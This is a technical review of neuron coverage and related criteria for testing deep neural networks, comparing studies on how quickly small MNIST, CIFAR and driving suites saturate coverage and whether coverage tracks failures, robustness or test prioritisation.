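DeepXplore saves only inputs on which the classifiers disagree, so even its small suites contain failures, or at least disagreements. With 2,000 seeds at the same threshold, Pei and colleagues found 1,073, 1,968 and 827 disagreements in the three digit classifiers. If about nine seeds are enough to fully cover every layer included in the measure, finding almost all of those disagreements would leave the coverage figure unchanged.

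### Two images, or a single digit

Sekhon and Fleming ran DeepXplore's code on LeNet-1, again with a threshold of 0 and only brightness changes. Two inputs were enough for 100% coverage, because most digits switch on every neuron in this network. They report that, after coverage was full, they found many more inputs on which the classifiers disagreed, but they give no count for LeNet-1 alone.

A suite can also reach full coverage while leaving out most of the classes. Usman and colleagues built suites of 800 MNIST images, some with all ten digits and some with only one, and ran them through another small classifier. At a threshold of 0, coverage was 100% even when all 800 images showed the same digit. At 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, coverage was highest for the suites with all ten digits. So coverage can reflect missing classes, as Pei and colleagues argued, but only if the threshold is high enough.

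Usman and colleagues also found that a tenth of the MNIST test set gave LeNet-5 as much neuron coverage as the whole set. They suggest that developers could use such results to shrink a test set, but that would be a bad idea here because it would discard about 650 known failures without lowering coverage. Their LeNet-5 was 92.8% accurate, so it got about 720 of the 10,000 images wrong, and a random tenth would contain only about 72 of those. Usman and colleagues also point out that the extra images are useful because they produce different levels of output in the same neurons.

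### Twenty-five images with faint noise

Several papers cite an experiment in which 25 MNIST images reached almost full coverage, but they give different accounts of it. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes the images only as randomly selected, as do Sekhon and Fleming. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) states that whenever "a neuron" was inactive, the experimenters sampled its value from 0 to 0.1, and that this gave complete coverage. Read literally, this would mean that they set the outputs of hidden neurons by hand, which would make the result worthless.

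The experiment appears in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the 2018 version of the work on sign-sign coverage. Sun and colleagues picked 25 test images at random for each of their ten digit classifiers. They added noise only to the black pixels, changing each value of 0 to a random value between 0 and 0.1. Coverage was almost 100% in all ten networks, and none of the altered images was an adversarial example. The paper gives no coverage figure for the same images without noise, so the experiment does not show that unaltered images would do as well.

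Sun and colleagues dropped the experiment from the 2019 journal version, where they remark only that a tester can trivially reach high neuron coverage by selecting a few of the non-adversarial tests their tool generated.

The 2018 paper does not say whether input pixels count as neurons, and counting them could weaken the result a good deal. Each network has 784 pixels, between 152 and 378 hidden neurons, and ten outputs, so pixels would make up between 67% and 83% of the total. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black, so ordinary digits would rarely cover them, whereas the noise covers them immediately. If Sun and colleagues did count pixels, much of the coverage came directly from adding noise to them. If they did not, the result is more interesting, because 25 faintly noisy digits activated nearly every hidden neuron.

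On either reading, a suite with almost full coverage exposed no adversarial examples, although the linear-programming search showed that the same ten networks have plenty of them. Sun and colleagues also tried random noise by itself. For each network, they sampled 100,000 variants of one test image, changing no pixel by more than 0.1, and found adversarial examples for only one of the ten networks. Noise this faint hardly ever changes a network's answer, so the 25 images were unlikely to expose that kind of failure, whatever their coverage.

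### What happens at higher thresholds

A few inputs are not enough for full coverage when the threshold is high. At 0.75, even the full MNIST test set left between 16% and 42% of the neurons uncovered in the three digit-classifying networks that Pei and colleagues tested. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of suites of 100 unaltered images, balanced across classes, in eight networks. The first four networks classify digits, the next two classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and the last two steer a car.

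| Network | Neurons | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | 478 | 96.1% | 61.2% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| FCNet10 | 3,206 | 78.5% | 16.8% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Conv1DNet | 35,410 | 68.1% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Conv2DNet | 15,230 | 95.0% | 23.9% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| ResNet56 | 532,490 | 95.1% | 26.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 563,210 | 96.5% | 12.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
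| DAVE2 | 82,669 | 78.1% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| DAVE2-N | 82,669 | 77.6% | 14.7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 85.6% | 22.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The same images can thus look like a nearly complete test suite or a nearly useless one, depending on the threshold the tester picks. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescale the activations in each layer, so the layer's strongest neuron always passes the threshold. A hundred images nevertheless covered only 4.3% of FCNet5's neurons, or about 21, so the same few neurons must have repeatedly been the strongest in their layers.

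Even a high threshold does not always prevent saturation. Pei and colleagues report that the full test set of 10,000 files for the PDF malware detectors reached 100% coverage in the same comparison where the digits fell short. The three detectors were between 96.15% and 96.47% accurate. If that accuracy refers to the same files, each detector misclassified roughly 350 to 385 of them. A tester who stopped at full coverage could have finished long before running all the files and missed some of these errors.

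### How coverage grows with the number of inputs

Most of these results follow from how often each neuron is active. Let $p_n$ be the share of inputs that push neuron $n$ above the threshold, and suppose that a tester draws $m$ inputs independently. The chance that all of them leave the neuron off is $(1-p_n)^m$, so the expected coverage is

$$E[NC] = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\left(1-(1-p_n)^m\right).$$

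The table gives the chance that a suite covers a single neuron.

| How often the neuron is on | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of inputs | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% of inputs | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose half the neurons in a network are on for 30% of inputs, 40% are on for 2% of inputs, and the remaining 10% are never on. Ten inputs would cover about 56% of the neurons, 100 inputs about 85%, and 1,000 inputs almost exactly 90%. Further testing would leave coverage at 90%. Raising the threshold lowers every $p_n$, which is why the columns in Harel-Canada and colleagues' results fall steeply from left to right.

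The formula also shows that a network's average activity is not enough to predict its coverage. In Pei and colleagues' pairs of digits, each image activated about 31% of LeNet-5's neurons. If every neuron activated for 31% of images, two images would cover about 141 neurons on average, but the real pairs covered only about 121 (different digits) or 94 (the same digit). Some neurons activate for nearly every image and others for very few, so a second image mostly activates neurons that the first already covered. For a given average, unequal frequencies always slow coverage after the first input.

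A tester who chooses each new input to target neurons that are still off needs fewer inputs than the formula suggests. Coverage-guided tools choose inputs this way. But full coverage is impossible if any neuron is off for every possible input.

Neurons that never turn on may be common. Usman and colleagues measured TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates from runway images how far a plane has strayed from the centre line. Its 7,386 test images gave 67.65% neuron coverage at thresholds of both 0 and 0.2. All four of the network's neuron coverage figures fit a total of 34 neurons, which would mean that 11 never turned on during testing. Usman and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the test set may be insufficient. But they also say that another network may not need one of its inactive neurons, which a developer could then remove.

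A tester can sometimes distinguish between these two explanations, but not from the coverage percentage alone. For a ReLU neuron in the first layer, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest possible sum is the bias plus all the positive weights. If that total is not above zero, no image can activate the neuron, and it should not count as a gap in the tests. The calculation is harder for deeper neurons because the tester has to know which combinations of earlier outputs can occur. A simpler check is to run the training data through the network. A neuron that stays off for all of it is probably unused, although an unusual input might still activate it.

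### Why coverage figures from different studies don't compare

Pei et al. and Usman et al. both ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through networks called LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 with a threshold of 0.75, but their results differ widely. The neuron counts for Usman et al. in this table are inferred from their percentages.

| Network | Pei and colleagues | Usman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 57.7% (30 of 52) | 23.8% (10 of 42) |
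| LeNet-4 | 76.4% (113 of 148) | 59.4% (82 of 138) |
| LeNet-5 | 83.6% (224 of 268) | 67.1% (173 of 258) |

The totals in each row differ by the ten final outputs, which explain only part of the gap. Even if all ten were covered, LeNet-1 would go from 10 of 42 to 20 of 52, or 38%, still well below 57.7%. The networks also had different weights. Pei and colleagues' LeNet-1 was 98.3% accurate, while Usman and colleagues' was 90.6% accurate. Usman and colleagues do not mention scaling, so it may account for some of the rest.

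The choice of which layers to count can make full coverage easier or harder to reach. Many classifiers turn their final scores into probabilities, which are all above zero and add up to 1. At a threshold of 0, a single image covers every final output. At 0.75, an image can cover at most one of them, so ten outputs take at least ten images, each giving a different output a probability above 0.75. Rescaling also changes how many images are needed. In a layer without ReLU, it sets the lowest output to 0 and leaves all the others above 0. Two images are then enough to cover the layer at a threshold of 0, provided that a different neuron is lowest each time.

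The biggest differences come from how each study counts feature maps. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in their DAVE-2 driving network. Harel-Canada and colleagues, who took their driving networks from DeepXplore, count 82,669. A count as low as the 52 for LeNet-1 is possible only if a whole map counts as one neuron, while the larger counts probably come from counting each position in the map separately. Harel-Canada and colleagues also count more than five times as many neurons in ResNet56, which classifies tiny 32-by-32 pictures, as Pei and colleagues count in ResNet50, which classifies ordinary photographs.

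Averaging a map makes coverage easier at a threshold of 0. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the average is above zero whenever any position is. A 24-by-24 map has 576 positions. If each were above zero for just 1% of images, independently of the others, the average would be above zero for 99.7% of images. Neighbouring positions tend to be above zero together, so the real figure would be lower. At a high threshold, averaging makes coverage harder, because one strong response among 576 barely raises the average.

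Comparing coverage figures measured by different methods can be misleading. At a threshold of 0.75, ten random images covered 2.5% of the driving network DAVE-2 by Pei and colleagues' method, while 100 images covered 0.7% by Harel-Canada and colleagues' method. More images from the same source should give higher coverage, so the lower figure reflects the measurement method rather than a weakness in the larger suite.

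The threshold can change without notice even within a single paper. In Pei and colleagues' paper, ten random digits covered 25.7% of LeNet-5's neurons, or about 69, at a threshold of 0.75. In their experiment with pairs of digits, one image activated about 84 neurons in the same network. A single image can hardly activate more neurons than ten images do at the same threshold, so the second experiment must have used a lower one, probably the default of 0.

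Sekhon and Fleming appear to have mixed thresholds too. They report that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of the neurons in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0. But 30.5% is also the mean of Pei and colleagues' figures for ten random digits at a threshold of 0.75, which are 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%. The figure also conflicts with Sekhon and Fleming's finding that most digits activate every neuron in LeNet-1. If ten digits cover nearly all of LeNet-1, the average must be at least about 33%, even if they cover nothing in the other two networks. The true figure at a threshold of 0 must be much higher, so their criterion based on triplets of neurons is harder to satisfy, relative to neuron coverage, than their comparison suggests.

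### Simple inputs and the finer criteria

Finer criteria need more inputs to saturate, but how many more again depends on a setting. On the standard test sets, Usman and colleagues measured multisection coverage (KMNC) of 85% to 99% in their three LeNets and ResNet20 when they divided each neuron's range into 10 sections, and 54% to 71% when they used 1,000. The formula for expected coverage applies here too, with sections in place of neurons. Fewer inputs fall in each narrower section, so a suite needs more inputs to reach them all. Those inputs can be near-duplicates. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, copies of 100 photographs with faint noise raised KMNC about three times as much as 10,000 different photographs did.

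Boundary criteria are harder to satisfy with natural images, but this has little to do with the quality of the tests. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) requires a neuron's output to exceed its maximum on the training data. If MNIST's 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source, each of the 70,000 is equally likely to produce a neuron's highest output, so the chance that a test image does so is one in seven, or 14.3%. *DeepGauge* found SNAC of 13.5% for LeNet-4, close to this prediction. Usman and colleagues found only about 1% for their LeNets, and it is not clear why.

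Unnatural images can push neurons outside their recorded ranges even when they are very simple. In a test of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data, Usman and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 100 images in a suite of 1,000. Before the change, no neuron left its range on more than about one image. Afterwards, at least one neuron did so on about 65. In this case the out-of-range values were a sign of a real fault, because the square was the trigger and made the network answer "7".

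But a few meaningless inputs outside the normal range can also satisfy these criteria. Take the six-neuron network again, and suppose that both numbers in its training inputs lay between −10 and 10. No neuron's output can then have exceeded 270 during training. The input (1000, 2000) produces outputs of 6,000, 0 and 1,000 in the first layer and 13,000, 13,000 and 3,000 in the second, so it covers five of the six neurons under SNAC. The input (0, −1000) covers the sixth, A2, by giving it an output of 2,000. These two inputs therefore reach 100% coverage, but they produce only on-off patterns that (1, 2) and (0, −1) also produce. A test generator for images can rule out such extremes by keeping pixel values within their normal limits, but those limits still allow meaningless images, such as a completely white one.

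## Whether suites with higher coverage find more failures

A few inputs can saturate neuron coverage at a low threshold, but coverage could still be useful below its maximum. For example, a suite that covers 60% of a network's neurons might usually find more failures than one that covers 40%. Researchers have studied this by building many suites, measuring the coverage and failures of each, and computing the correlation. The correlation depends heavily on how they build the suites.

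### How suite size and adversarial examples create a correlation

Imagine a classifier that gets 10% of natural images and all adversarial examples wrong, and three suites to test it:

| Suite | Natural images | Adversarial examples | Neuron coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 85% | 10 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 94% | 550 |

Coverage and failures both rise with the size of the suite, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show that coverage is a sign of failures. Suite B has ten times as many failures as suite A because it has ten times as many images, and the error rate is 10% in both. Expected coverage also grows with suite size, even if failing images activate exactly the same neurons as the others.

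Suites B and C are the same size, but half of C's images come from an attack. The attack causes 500 failures, and its changes to the pixels may also activate more neurons, whether or not they cause a failure. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, adversarial changes that didn't alter the network's answers still raised boundary coverage. A correlation between coverage and failures across suites like B and C may therefore only show that attacks activate more neurons, which doesn't help a tester choose between two sets of ordinary photographs.

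Each adversarial set in *DeepGauge* doubled the size of the suite, so the rise in coverage may have come from the number of added images rather than from their being adversarial. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, compared adding adversarial images with adding the same number of ordinary ones, using a ResNet-20 classifier. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images reached 58.5% multisection coverage (KMNC). Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples raised this to 63.8%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.5%. A revised version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), reports a wider gap for digits, where coverage rose from 61.5% to 65.9% with adversarial images and to 68.8% with ordinary ones.

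Many studies nevertheless did not control for suite size. Guo and colleagues list nine that added failing inputs to a suite to see whether coverage rose, and five that varied the number of failing inputs but kept the suite's size fixed.

### Natural inputs in suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues used nine combinations of network and dataset, covering digits, photographs, driving and spoken words. For each combination, they drew 500 random suites of 1,000 natural inputs. They measured neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, four of the finer criteria from *DeepGauge* and both forms of surprise coverage. They computed the rank correlation between each measure and the share of a suite's inputs that the network got wrong.

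Of the 61 correlations, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were positive but weak, and 3 were negative. All were between about −0.2 and 0.2. The correlations for neuron coverage ranged from −0.07 to 0.18, and only the highest, for the VGG-19 image classifier, was significant. It accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to a shortage of natural failures, which leaves random suites with nearly the same error rate. That explanation fits the digit classifier, which was 98.7% accurate and so would get about 13 images wrong in a typical suite. It is less convincing for the two ImageNet classifiers, which got about a third of their images wrong, or more than 300 per suite. Their correlations were still between −0.21 and 0.19.

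The experiment is limited because random suites from one dataset resemble each other. Two of VGG-19's suites would typically differ by only about 20 failures out of 350. A suite deliberately filled with unusual photographs might differ much more in both coverage and failures, and these correlations don't show how such a suite would rank by coverage.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also got a negative result when they compared equal-sized suites of natural images. Neuron coverage rarely correlated significantly with the number of faults the suites revealed.

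### What changes when the suites contain adversarial examples

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with suites that mixed natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. The table gives the correlation between likelihood-based surprise coverage and the share of failures for seven of the nine networks. The adversarial inputs came from the Carlini–Wagner attack for the image classifiers, a change in lighting for the driving network and an audio attack for the speech network.

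| Network and data | Neuron coverage, natural only | Neuron coverage, mixed | Surprise coverage, natural only | Surprise coverage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.03 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
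| Dave, driving | 0.07 | −0.86 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | 0.08 | −0.77 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Adversarial inputs have no consistent effect on the correlation between neuron coverage and failures. The correlation becomes strongly negative in the driving and speech networks, where suites with higher coverage tend to find fewer failures, and stays weak in the image classifiers. Adversarial inputs make surprise coverage a much better predictor of failures on digits, driving and speech, but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Chen and colleagues think this difference arises because the surprise score depends on the class the network predicts, which is more often wrong on harder datasets.

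The type of attack can determine whether suites with higher coverage contain more failures or fewer. Yan and colleagues built 500 suites of 800 inputs for each network and attack. Between 0% and 70% of the inputs in each suite caused failures. Across six image classifiers, the correlation between neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and the share of failures was 0.47 to 0.80 when the adversarial examples came from FGSM, which changes every pixel once by the same amount. With Carlini–Wagner examples, the correlation was −0.34 to −0.04.

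A wrong answer counts as a failure whichever attack causes it, so this criterion must be responding to the distortion. Yan and colleagues similarly conclude that FGSM tends to move images further from the originals, which pushes more neurons outside their normal range. They warn that some of its images may be irrelevant to the network's task.

Their design can't fully separate failures from distortion. They added adversarial examples because natural failures were scarce, but used natural data for the inputs that the network got right. So when a network is accurate, a suite with more failures almost always has more adversarial images.

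The two versions of the study also disagree. For Carlini–Wagner examples on LeNet-5, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between KMNC and the share of failures, while Yan and colleagues found −0.94. Both divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections. Yan and colleagues say the negative result arises because failing inputs cluster in sections near the ends of each neuron's range, so a suite with more of them reaches fewer sections. That doesn't explain the earlier positive result. The first team wrote its own KMNC code, while the second adapted code from the measure's inventors. The teams also mixed their suites differently. Because its correlation with failures can change this much, KMNC is a poor basis for judging a suite.

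Results for surprise coverage are also sensitive to the upper limit on the scores it counts, which is meant to exclude meaningless inputs. The strong correlations came from setting the limit at the highest score observed, which excludes nothing. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to leave out the top 10% of scores, the correlation on digits fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, it fell from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85. There is no established rule for setting this limit.

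### Coverage and the number of classes

The most favourable result for neuron coverage is that it tends to rise with the number of classes in a suite. Yan and colleagues varied that number from a tenth of the classes to all of them, while keeping the suite's size and share of failures fixed. The correlation between neuron coverage and the number of classes was between 0.65 and 1.00 in all six image classifiers. Top-k coverage did about as well, while surprise coverage showed no clear positive relationship. These correlations use the median coverage of 100 suites at each step, which hides the scatter between individual suites, but they support Pei and colleagues' claim that inputs from different classes activate different neurons.

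Yan and colleagues then built suites from only a tenth of the classes and varied the share of failures again. Neuron coverage now correlated with failures at 0.38 to 0.96. The correlation weakened as they added classes.

A suite of handwritten 4s shows why this could happen. If the network classifies one altered 4 as a 9, that image probably activates some neurons that normally respond to 9s. No other image in the suite has activated them, so coverage rises. The same failure does not raise coverage in a suite that already contains plenty of 9s.

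Yan and colleagues conclude that structural and surprise coverage complement each other, with structural coverage more useful when a suite has few classes and surprise coverage useful for any number of classes. They suggest using structural coverage first, to produce varied failures from one class at a time, and then surprise coverage. Using structural coverage this way has little value for judging an existing suite. If a tester knows that every image shows a 4, any other answer from the network is a failure, and the tester can count these failures without measuring coverage.

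When suite size is held fixed, neuron coverage no longer correlates usefully with failures on natural inputs. It still correlates with the number of classes in the suite, and on some datasets surprise coverage still correlates with the share of adversarial examples, provided its upper limit is set high.

### Coverage and the robustness of a network

Another group of studies varies the network instead of the suite. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, using adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. They measured the standard test set's coverage of each network and compared it with two measures of the network's robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how much an input can change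 before the network's answer changes, and the Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output.

Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage had a Kendall's tau correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Kendall's tau compares networks in pairs, so a value of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 64% of pairs, ignoring ties. Among the finer criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) correlated positively with CLEVER, weakly and only on CIFAR-10.

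Suite size can't explain these results, because all the networks for a given dataset were tested on the same images. But the study doesn't show whether one suite is better than another for a given network. The networks ranged from small LeNets to ResNet-101, and a network's design can affect both its coverage and its robustness. Dong and colleagues found that some correlations, particularly those involving measures of the attacks, reversed in one family of networks.

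They also checked whether coverage predicts the benefit of retraining by comparing each retrained network's change in robustness with the coverage that the adversarial examples had added to the test set. They found no significant correlation for any criterion except top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, where it was negative. A software test can help a developer fix the specific bug it reveals, but retraining changes the whole network, so a more thorough set of examples does not necessarily make the network more robust.

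In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tested the related idea that attacks exploit parts of a network that training left unused. They used their own coverage measure, which is highest when each neuron's values spread evenly over its range, and trained networks to increase it while learning the task. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

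| Training method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Rewarding coverage | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| With PGD examples | 88% | 91% | 71% |

Rewarding coverage roughly doubled accuracy under this attack, but training on adversarial examples worked far better. Combining the two methods gave no improvement over adversarial training alone. Piat and colleagues think the coverage reward acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops the network from fitting its training data too closely.

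They also altered test images to raise coverage, without trying to cause mistakes. The accuracy of the ordinary networks fell only slightly, from 95% to 92% on SVHN, from 93% to 91% on Fashion-MNIST and from 82% to 81% on CIFAR-10. When they added the coverage goal to the PGD attack, the attack became much weaker, and accuracy on SVHN rose from 24% to 90%. They gave coverage a weight of 100 in this search, so the goal of causing mistakes may have had little influence on it. The result from raising coverage alone is more informative, because it shows that a set of images can gain coverage while producing few additional failures.

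### Ordering tests by coverage or by uncertainty

Coverage could also help testers decide which images to label first. If the network is more likely to fail on images that add coverage, a tester who starts with them will find failures sooner. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with ordering images by how uncertain the network is about them.

The tests were ordered by coverage in two ways. The first ranks images from highest to lowest individual coverage. The second repeatedly chooses the image that adds the most coverage to those already chosen, then uses the first method for the remaining images once none of them adds any.

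Their uncertainty score uses only the probabilities $p_i$ that the network gives to the classes:

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If a network assigns its two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.18. If it assigns each class 0.5, the score is 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. Images with the highest scores come first.

Feng and colleagues rated each order on a scale where 0 means all the failures come last and 1 means they all come first. A random order would average 0.5. The table gives the results for LeNet-5 on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and on those images plus about 40,000 adversarial ones. In the coverage orders, each next image was the one that added the most coverage.

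| Basis of the order | Test images | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.658 | 0.490 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 0.638 | 0.340 |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 0.599 | not finished in 12 hours |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 0.384 | 0.307 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 1 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

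Ordering the test images by uncertainty gave a nearly perfect order and took less than half a second, while ordering them by KMNC took more than nine hours. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, networks retrained on the first 10% of adversarial images in the uncertainty order averaged 96% accuracy on other adversarial images, compared with 83% to 85% for the coverage orders.

Some of the coverage scores are suspicious, however. Every image has the same top-k coverage on its own, and 86 images were enough to reach the maximum for the whole test set, so almost all the remaining images were tied. Feng and colleagues say they order ties at random, which should give a score near 0.5, not 0.023. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and all six versions of the boundary criteria also scored between 0.637 and 0.639, though they measure different things. How the program ordered tied images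 may have determined these results more than coverage did.

KMNC and neuron coverage at 0.75 are fairer tests of whether higher coverage finds more failures because they distinguish more images. KMNC did slightly better than chance. Neuron coverage at 0.75 did worse than chance, so images that activated more neurons were less likely to be failures. Even at this threshold, 22 images covered 84% of the neurons, as many as the entire test set did.

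Ranking images by the network's uncertainty is clearly better than using neuron coverage for finding failures quickly among unlabelled images. However, it puts confident mistakes last and doesn't provide a rule for when to stop testing. The first few hundred failures it finds may also share a single cause.

Activity inside the network can still help with this task if testers use it differently. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, apply a mild change, such as a small rotation or blur, to each image $x$ to get $x'$. They then add up how much the outputs $N_i$ of the most sensitive neurons change:

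$$\sum_i |N_i(x) - N_i(x')|.$$

Huang and colleagues score each image by adding up how much each neuron's output changes when the image is altered, and they rank the images with the highest totals first. If two neurons output 0.4 and 0.5 for an image and 0.3 and 0.3 for its altered version, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. On MNIST images with everyday distortions rather than adversarial ones, a LeNet-1 classifier failed on 81.8% of the top 5%. Huang and colleagues report that this was 20% higher than with other methods, which included neuron coverage, KMNC and the uncertainty score. Their score measures how unstable the network's response to an image is, regardless of whether another test has already activated the same neurons.

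### Flagging an unfamiliar input

Unusual neuron activity can also show that an input is unlike the training data. Guo and colleagues describe methods that use coverage information to identify adversarial inputs, including surprise adequacy and a method by Rossolini and colleagues. In 2023, Yibing Liu and colleagues proposed another method, neuron activation coverage, which records how often the training data puts each neuron into each state. A state combines the neuron's output with its influence on the network's answer. An input that puts many neurons into rare states is probably unfamiliar. The method separated familiar from unfamiliar images well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

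Liu and colleagues also found that networks tend to perform better on unfamiliar data when their training data covers more of these states. This supports using training data coverage to help choose between networks, but it doesn't show whether one test suite will find more failures than another in the same network.

Even if coverage can flag individual unfamiliar inputs, it doesn't necessarily show how many of them a suite contains, because it counts each neuron or region only once. Suppose a suite of 1,000 images contains 50 unfamiliar ones, all of which push the same neuron above its normal range. A detector can flag all 50, but SNAC counts one covered neuron, the same as if the suite contained only one such image. A single white image that pushes 40 neurons above their normal ranges would raise SNAC forty times as much as those 50 images, but a detector could flag only one input.

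This may also explain why surprise coverage did so well on adversarial digits. If the scores are widely spread across the 1,000 narrow intervals, each additional adversarial image is likely to reach a new one, so coverage works almost like a count of unusual inputs. Chen and colleagues found that it stops working this way when adversarial images have very similar scores, because many of them fall into the same few intervals. A detector could still flag all of those images, but they would barely raise the suite's coverage.

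## What happens when tests are generated to raise coverage

Most of the correlations between coverage and failures come from suites that researchers assembled without trying to raise coverage. Coverage-guided tools generate tests specifically to raise it, and may do so in ways that ordinary data rarely would. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a coverage goal to two standard attacks, so that they could vary the strength of that goal and see how the tests changed.

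### Adding a coverage goal to an attack

To an attack's usual goal of causing a mistake with a small change, Harel-Canada and colleagues added another, which is to spread activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; \alpha\, L(h(x+\delta), y) + \lVert \delta \rVert_p + \lambda \sum_l div(out_l(x+\delta), U),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $h$ is the network and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ falls as the network's answer moves away from $y$, the second term keeps the change small, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the new term, $out_l$ is the outputs of layer $l$ and $U$ is a perfectly even distribution. The function $div$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active and grows as the activity concentrates in a few. The weight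 $\lambda$ sets how hard the search pursues evenness. They extended PGD in the same way.

Suppose the four neurons in a layer output 8, 1, 1 and 0. Scaled to the range from 0 to 1, these become 1, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, so one neuron passes a threshold of 0.2. If the search changes the outputs to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scaled values become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and three neurons pass. The divergence, calculated from each output's share of the total, falls from 0.75 to 0.11.

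At a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron passes in either case, so evenness and coverage are different things. At a threshold of 0.2, the altered suites had on average 17% more coverage, in relative terms, than the original images. But in the driving network DAVE2 at a threshold of 0.75, they had 16% less.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks, starting from images balanced across the classes. The suites differed in the attack and its strength, in the layers that the new term acted on, and in $\lambda$, which ranged from 0 to 100,000. They scored each suite on three qualities:

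- **Attack success**, the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For the driving networks, they divided steering angles into 25 ranges of 2 degrees and counted an answer in the wrong range as a failure.
- **Naturalness**, which they measured in two ways on colour photographs and road scenes. The Inception Score uses a separate image classifier, and is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the average and spread of that classifier's internal features between the altered images and the originals. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.
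- **Evenness of the predicted classes**, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k / \log |C|$, where $p_k$ is the share of images that the network puts in class $k$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes. It is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if every image gets the same answer.

For each quality, they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage, covering different networks, attacks and thresholds (and both measures of naturalness). They called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7.

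| Quality | Strong and positive | Negative, of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The average attack success rate also fell as $\lambda$, the weight of the new term, grew. It was 65% with $\lambda$ at 0, 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000.

### Whether pursuing coverage does harm

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their summary that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Elsewhere they more cautiously describe the result as a lack of correlation, not causation, and write, "We do not claim that NC is useless."

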